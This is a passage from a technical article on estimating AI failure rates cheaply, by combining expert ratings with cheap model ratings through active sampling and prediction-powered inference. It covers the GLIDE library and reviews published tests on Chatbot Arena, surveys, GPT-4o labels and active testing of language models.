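| Effective sample size | 980 plain expert ratings | What the cheap ratings added |
| Total cost | $10,000 | What the study really cost, including any burn-in |

Comparing the number of expert ratings with the plan can also reveal simple mistakes. The plan in the GLIDE tutorial is to send 9.3% of conversations to a human, but the tutorial reports an actual rate of 8.3%. That figure is too low because the code counts the human-rated conversations twice in the denominator. The correct rate is 425 out of 4,669, or 9.1%.

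To measure coverage, the evaluator takes a dataset in which every prompt has an expert rating, hides the ratings, and runs the entire procedure many times with new draws. The share of intervals that contain the full dataset's average expert rating should match their stated confidence level. With 1,000 runs, the measured coverage of a valid 95% interval will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%.

An interval that contains the true value more often than its confidence level in these tests isn't necessarily too wide for its purpose, because the tests use a fixed dataset while the usual interval is meant for a wider population. GLIDE's *Case Study* uses 1,000 random seeds, 100 labels and 90% intervals on a benchmark of 568 conversations with AI agents. If the labels are drawn at random without replacement, the ordinary interval from the human labels alone should contain the benchmark's rate about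 93% of the time. Ma and Candès found the same kind of excess in their chest X-ray tests, and it disappeared when they used the variance for a fixed dataset.

An effective sample size is hard to interpret without its baseline. With the best active policy and $10,000, the running example has a standard error of 1.24 points from 456 expert ratings. Reaching the same standard error would take about 1,040 expert ratings with no cheap ones, or about 710 if they were spread uniformly over the same prompts and combined with the cheap ratings. A third baseline divides each expert rating by its query probability and ignores the cheap ratings, which gives a very noisy estimate. The effective sample size against that baseline would be about 1,740, assuming that failures are equally common on easy and hard prompts.

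The GLIDE tutorial reports an effective sample size of 1,374 from 575 human ratings. But its interval of ±2.0 points is about what 810 plain human ratings would give at the estimated failure rate. The 1,374 figure probably comes from comparing the result with a weighted average of the human ratings.

Leaving out the cost of the burn-in can make savings look larger than they are. When Angelopoulos and colleagues test burn-in policies, their budgets include only the money spent afterwards. The expert-only method also gets the burn-in ratings, so the comparison is fair, but the percentage saving applies only to spending after the burn-in. If a burn-in costs $4,040 and the active policy then saves half of a further $10,000, the saving across the whole study is 36%.

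### Software

GLIDE is an open-source Python library for estimating averages, such as failure rates and differences between two systems on the same prompts. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes its design, which separates sampling, human annotation and estimation. A sampler returns the query probabilities and which prompts were chosen. After experts rate those prompts, an estimator returns the corrected estimate, its interval and the effective sample size. The evaluator has to add the other items in the table.

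The library offers uniform, stratified, active and cost-optimal samplers. Two details of these affect the method described here:

- The active sampler makes the query probability proportional to whatever score the user supplies. For the square-root rule, the user has to supply √u(x).
- The stratified sampler's version of Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation of the cheap ratings in each group, not of the gap between expert and cheap ratings. If the cheap rater flags the same share of easy and hard prompts, this sampler will send both to the expert equally often.

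The estimator must match the sampler. GLIDE's *Evaluation Workflow* recommends PPI++ for a uniform sample and ASI, which calculates the corrected mean, for samples with unequal probabilities. PPI++ does not account for the sampling probabilities, so using it after active sampling can give a badly wrong answer. In the running example, half the expert ratings are on hard prompts. If all the disagreements are false alarms, the unweighted correction would give an estimate of about 9% when the true failure rate is 20%.

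Martinon and colleagues recommend confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when there are at least 50 human labels, and a bootstrap for smaller samples. A bootstrap resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. They tested the bootstrap on simulated ratings, using 500 human labels, 1,000 further cheap ratings and 90% intervals. Coverage stayed close to 90% whether the correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.1 or 0.9. The effective sample size was about 500 at the lower correlation and about 1,100 at the higher one.

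The threshold of 50 is less reliable when disagreements are rare in a large group. In the overconfident example from the previous section, about 70 expert ratings of easy prompts were too few for a reliable interval. The number of disagreements found in the low-score band is a better guide than the number of ratings.

An evaluator can use ppi_py for other targets, such as regression coefficients. This older library covers more kinds of estimate but lacks several of the newer sampling methods. Ma and Candès have published code for OPAL, which handles odds ratios and other comparisons between groups.

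## What tests on real ratings have found

Researchers test policies for buying expert ratings the same way they test coverage, by hiding the ratings in a fully rated dataset and repeating the draw many times. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies this way on four datasets, repeating each test 2,000 times.

### An AI model as the expert

Their main test used Chatbot Arena, which had about 57,000 comparisons between 64 models. The researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, the pair with the most comparisons (1,073). They used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the expert instead of the existing votes from the site's users. Gemini judged each comparison ten times, five with the answers in each order, and the majority verdict became H. The cheap rater was Gemma-3 4B, a small model that they had fine-tuned to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models. Its rating G was a probability,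 and the error score was G(1 − G).

With settings carried over from the other pairs, the active policy reached a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the expert-only budget. Root mean squared error equals the standard error when the estimate is unbiased.

A standard error of 5 points is not very precise, since the 95% interval extends nearly 10 points either side of the estimate. Reaching it never takes more than 100 expert ratings, because the variance of a rating between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. The saving at that point is therefore worth at most about 60 Gemini verdicts. The researchers write that the savings become more pronounced at higher precision, but they measure savings in units of budget. In their theory, the percentage saved doesn't depend on the budget, so the number of units saved grows with the size of the study.

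In a second version, the researchers kept only the quarter of comparisons with the lowest error scores and the quarter with the highest. The active policy then needed about 50% of the expert-only budget, a smaller saving than the 60% on the full set, but its lead over the uniform policy was larger. On the full set that lead was fairly small, so an evaluator using the best uniform rate would have had most of the saving too. The researchers describe the split as partly manipulated because they chose the comparisons using the same scores that the policy later used to decide when to consult the expert. The second version therefore tests the active policy under favorable conditions and doesn't measure how common those conditions are.

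The cheap rater also had advantages that it would rarely have with a human expert. Gemma had learned to imitate this expert, and the budget does not count the Gemini verdicts used to train it. Taking the majority of ten verdicts removed most of the expert's random variation, which no cheap rater can predict.

### Human raters and human labels

The other three datasets have human ratings or labels. In AQA (Attributed Question Answering), people judged whether an answer was both correct and supported by the document cited for it. The cheap rater was a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, which estimated only whether the document supported the answer. In Seahorse, people judged whether a source document supported a summary, and the cheap rater was a larger model fine-tuned for the same judgment. In ImageNet, the target was an image classifier's accuracy, measured against human labels,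 and the cheap rating was the classifier's confidence in its own label.

The researchers started each test with a burn-in of 200 prompts. On AQA, both policies did better than experts alone, and the active policy was only slightly ahead of the uniform one. On ImageNet, both did far better than experts alone and about as well as each other. On Seahorse, the cheap rater was poor on every kind of prompt, so neither policy gained much. The paper concludes that the best uniform rate always gives a substantial improvement, but this is hard to reconcile with the small gains on Seahorse.

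These results give an evaluator who uses human experts a good reason to buy cheap ratings, if the cheap rater is reasonably accurate. They give a much weaker reason to vary the query probability from prompt to prompt, at least when G(1 − G) is the error score.

### How the design affects the results

Stored ratings are a fair test of the statistics because the random draw works the same way whether the expert answers now or answered years ago. But they can't reveal the problems that come with a live expert, who may skip prompts, get tired, or rate the same response differently on another day.

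The researchers assumed an unlimited supply of prompts, which they simulated by sampling from each dataset with replacement. If a cheap rating costs 1% as much as an expert rating and experts rate 10% of prompts, the price of 300 expert ratings would cover about 2,700 comparisons. That is about two and a half times the 1,073 comparisons in the Chatbot Arena test. The results therefore hold for an evaluator who can always collect more comparisons of the same kind. An evaluator limited to those 1,073 would gain less over using experts alone, because the money saved on expert ratings couldn't buy new prompts.

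Leaving the burn-in out of the budget matters even more for small studies. The 200 expert ratings in the burn-in already bring the standard error down to 3.5 points or less, so an evaluator who needs a standard error of only 5 points would reach that target before the burn-in ended. Only evaluators who already have suitable settings from earlier evaluations can get the 60% saving on Chatbot Arena.

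The researchers' "oracle" policy, which used the actual squared gap on each prompt, overstates what better error scores could achieve. Suppose the cheap rater gives every prompt a 20% probability of failure and is perfectly calibrated. The conditional error is then 0.16 on every prompt, so no real policy can beat a uniform rate. The oracle policy is given the actual gaps in advance, 0.8 on prompts that fail and 0.2 on the others, so it sends failures to the expert four times as often. If cheap ratings were nearly free, its variance would be 36% lower than the uniform policy's.

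A fairer comparison would group similar prompts, for instance by topic and confidence, and use the full dataset to calculate each group's average squared gap. A policy based on those averages would show how much an evaluator could gain from good error scores.

### Surveys, incomes and proteins

The tests by Zrnic and Candès came earlier and didn't involve language models. Two of them used the Pew survey described earlier and treated people's answers about Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's political messaging as the expert ratings. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, provided the cheap ratings by predicting each person's answer from facts such as age and party. Another test used the Californian census data on age and income. The last test estimated whether proteins with a certain chemical modification are more likely to contain a region without a fixed structure. The expensive labels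 were laboratory measurements, and the cheap ones were predictions from the AI system AlphaFold.

The researchers report the percentage of labels that active sampling saved compared with using labels alone, and compared with uniform sampling using the same predictions. From these two percentages, we can estimate how many labels each method needs to match 100 labels used alone.

| Quantity estimated | Labels alone | Uniform | Active |
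|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Relationship between age and income | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Odds ratio for proteins | 100 | 32 | 25 |

In the survey and protein tests, most of the saving came from the predictions, and choosing which cases to label added a smaller one. The income test was different, for two reasons that don't apply to most AI evaluations. First, incomes vary widely, so a prediction can be off by a lot, whereas a prediction of a 0-or-1 rating can be off by at most 1. Second, the target was a regression coefficient, which depends more on some people's incomes than on others'. The active policy took this into account, unlike the uniform one.

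The savings also don't account for the labels needed to train the predictors. Zrnic and Candès trained XGBoost on half of the survey and census data and ran the tests on the other half. The predictor therefore had as many training labels as there were people in the test set, which is more than an evaluator new to a task would have.

In the updating test, which started with a predictor trained on only ten answers, active sampling without retraining needed about 17% more labels than uniform sampling, judging by the reported percentages. With retraining, it needed about 30% fewer for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. But the uniform method kept the original predictor throughout, though it could have been retrained on the labels it collected. Some of the saving therefore comes from better predictions rather than a better choice of whom to ask.

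#### Why a flawed rule still gained

Active sampling saved around 25% over uniform sampling in the survey tests, even though it used the proportional rule, which is no better than a uniform rate when the scores are accurate. The saving probably arose because Zrnic and Candès mixed the rule with a uniform rate for safety.

In the running example, if the average query probability is p, the proportional rule gives easy prompts a probability of 0.25p and hard ones 4p. Averaging these with the uniform rate p gives 0.625p and 2.5p, the same four-to-one ratio as the square-root rule. An equal mix of these two policies, which are equally good on their own, is therefore the best possible policy.

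The mix doesn't always land exactly on the square-root rule, but it always helps if the scores are accurate and no probability reaches 1. Write s for a prompt's conditional error divided by the average. With a share t of the uniform rate in the mix, the part of the variance that depends on the policy is proportional to the average of

s/((1 − t)s + t).

This average is 1 for the proportional rule (t = 0) and for the uniform rate (t = 1). For any t in between, the expression is concave in s. By Jensen's inequality, its average is then below 1, its value at the average s, unless s is the same for every prompt.

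### Text labels from GPT-4o

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, came closer to AI evaluation by using a language model as the cheap rater. They had GPT-4o label each text and then state how likely its label was to be right. As human labels came in, they trained a model to predict, from this stated confidence, the squared gap between GPT-4o's label and the human label, and updated it after every 50 or 100 human labels. They set the probability of requesting a human label according to the square root of the predicted squared gap, and used power tuning to set the weight on GPT-4o's labels.

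The texts were 5,480 online requests that people had rated for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming, and 2,000 news articles labeled as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The table shows the gain in effective sample size over using 500 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value from the full set of human labels.

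| Quantity estimated | Active | Uniform | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

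GPT-4o's labels alone were a poor substitute for human ones. On the headlines, using them reversed the direction of the relationship, even though GPT-4o agreed with people most on this task (a kappa of 0.57). The intervals from active sampling contained the right value in 91% to 97% of trials.

The gap between the active and uniform columns may not be due only to choosing which items humans label. The uniform method also lacked power tuning, so it gave GPT-4o's labels full weight even where they were inaccurate.

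A test by Gligorić and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They added random noise to GPT-4o's confidence on the headlines until it was hardly any higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. The gain fell only from 43% to 41%, when it should have mostly disappeared if the choice of headlines had produced it. The researchers credit power tuning, which uses the labels sensibly even when the confidence carries no information. A uniform policy with power tuning might have done almost as well.

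The largest gain, 319%, probably came from how the policy chose requests for human labeling. The effect of words like "we" on politeness is estimated by comparing requests that contain them with requests that don't, and the policy favored the requests that mattered most to that comparison. If one request in ten contained such a word and ratings varied equally in both groups, dividing the human labels equally between the groups would raise the effective sample size by about 180%, even without GPT-4o. Dividing labels this way helps when comparing subgroups but not when estimating an overall failure rate.

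The shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles are the closest match to a failure rate. The active policy's effective sample size was 8% higher than the uniform method's for the left-leaning share and 2% higher for the right-leaning share. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the differences were 13% and 11%. These small gains include the effect of power tuning.

The gains over human labels alone may also be overstated. The paper describes that baseline as its own estimator with λ set to zero, which under its formula for a mean is noisier than a plain average. If a third of the articles lean left, the variance is 37% higher, more than enough to account for the whole 30% gain. But the paper's general variance formula implies a plain average, so it isn't certain which version the researchers used.

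The reported agreement suggests the noisier one. If the three leanings were equally common, a kappa of 0.43 would mean that GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 38% of articles. The uniform method could gain 21% and 61% over a plain average only if the disagreement rate were about 28% or lower. This doesn't affect the comparison between active and uniform sampling, because the baseline cancels out.

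The figures for the headlines are also inconsistent. The gain with 500 labels is 103% in the main results but 43% in the noise test before any noise is added. The uniform method gained 14% in the main results but lost 3% in the noise test. The direction of the results seems more reliable than their size.

### Active testing

A separate line of research, called active testing, uses a second model (the surrogate) to choose the prompts but leaves that model's judgments out of the estimate. Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for classifiers, and Gabrielle Berrada and colleagues extended it to large language models in 2025. The surrogate predicts where the system is likely to fail, and the evaluator buys more labels there, then weights the labels to remove the bias this selection introduces.

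Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the idea to models that write out their answers. Their method works as follows:

1. A small surrogate model answers every question ten times.
2. The evaluator groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ q · ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all ten answers agree.
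3. The questions with zero entropy form one bin, and the rest go into four bins of equal size in order of entropy.
4. Each bin gets labels in proportion to its number of questions times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of answers in the largest group.
5. The evaluator labels a random sample from each bin and weights the bin averages by the number of questions in each bin.

If a surrogate gives one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, the semantic entropy is 0.80 and the largest group's share is 0.7. The constant 0.75 acts as a high floor on the query probability. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, a question in the most uncertain bin is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one for which the surrogate gave the same answer every time.

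Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, with 3,000 trials for each setting, using the answer key in place of the expert. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same mean squared error. Random sampling here uses labels without any cheap ratings, so it matches the expert-only policy.

| Benchmark | Questions | Surrogate and system | Random sampling | Active testing | Saving |
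|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

A further test on MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and the 9B system, measured how much of the gain comes from sorting the questions into bins and how much from labeling a larger share of some bins than others. Sorting the questions and labeling the same share of each bin reduced the mean squared error by 9% on average over five budgets. Allocating the labels unevenly raised the reduction to 16%. Neyman's rule reached 17% using the true standard deviation in each bin, which no evaluator could know in advance.

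Small differences in these results are mostly chance. With 3,000 trials, a ratio of two mean squared errors has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the trials are independent. At a budget of 100 labels, the practical rule's mean squared error was 80.7% of the random sample's, while the theoretical optimum's was 85.7%. That advantage can't be real, because the optimum is by definition the best allocation for those bins. The tests are therefore too noisy to show whether five bins are better than eight, but the gain from directing the labels is large enough to be real.

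Liu and colleagues tested the older active testing method on written answers, combining its weighting scheme, LURE, first with the uncertainty of individual words and then with semantic entropy. Neither version beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to the very large weights given to questions where the surrogate was wrongly confident. This is the same problem as an overconfident error score, and bins with a high minimum allocation avoid it.

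The savings in the table leave out the cost of running the surrogate. If each label cost $20, the 74 labels saved on MMLU-Pro would be worth $1,480. The surrogate has to answer all 12,032 questions ten times, so it would pay for itself only if ten answers to a question cost less than 12 cents. On MMBench the limit is under 6 cents. Small models should easily meet both limits on short questions, but perhaps not on long tasks with many steps.

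Unlike the corrected mean, active testing doesn't use cheap ratings of the system's responses, so the evaluator has to run the system only on the questions chosen for labeling. On MMLU-Pro, that means 266 questions instead of 12,032. For an AI agent that costs several dollars per task, running fewer tasks could save more than buying fewer labels. But the evaluator gives up the gain from cheap ratings, which accounted for most of the saving in the survey and protein tests.

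### The results side by side

The table gives each result as a saving in cost or expert ratings at equal precision. For example, a 30% gain in effective sample size is a 23% saving. All four studies used stored ratings or labels, so none paid an expert during the test. The newest system they evaluated was GPT-5.4, and an answer key took the place of the expert. Choi and colleagues' audits included the later GPT-5.5 but also used an answer key.

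| Study and target | Expert and cheap rater | Saving over experts alone | Saving over uniform | Source of error scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma-3 4B | About 60% | Small | Cheap rater's probability |
| Same, easiest and hardest quarters | Same | About 50% | Larger | Same |
| Same, AQA | People, T5 | Moderate, after burn-in | Small | Same |
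| Same, ImageNet | Human labels, the classifier itself | Large, after burn-in | About zero | Same |
| Same, Seahorse | People, mT5 | Small, after burn-in | Small | Same |
| Zrnic and Candès, survey | Respondents, XGBoost | 70% to 85% | About 25% | Predicted probability |
| Same, income | Census answers, XGBoost | About 80% | Over 60% | Trained error model |
| Same, proteins | Laboratory measurements, AlphaFold | Over 75% | 20% to 25% | Predicted probability |
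| Gligorić and colleagues, political leaning | People, GPT-4o | 23% and 39%, baseline uncertain | 7% and 2%, including power tuning | Stated confidence and error model |
| Same, politeness and headlines | People, GPT-4o | 23% to 76% | 36% to 78%, including power tuning | Same |
| Liu and colleagues, four benchmarks | Answer key, no cheap ratings | 15% to 28% | Not tested | Surrogate's repeated answers |
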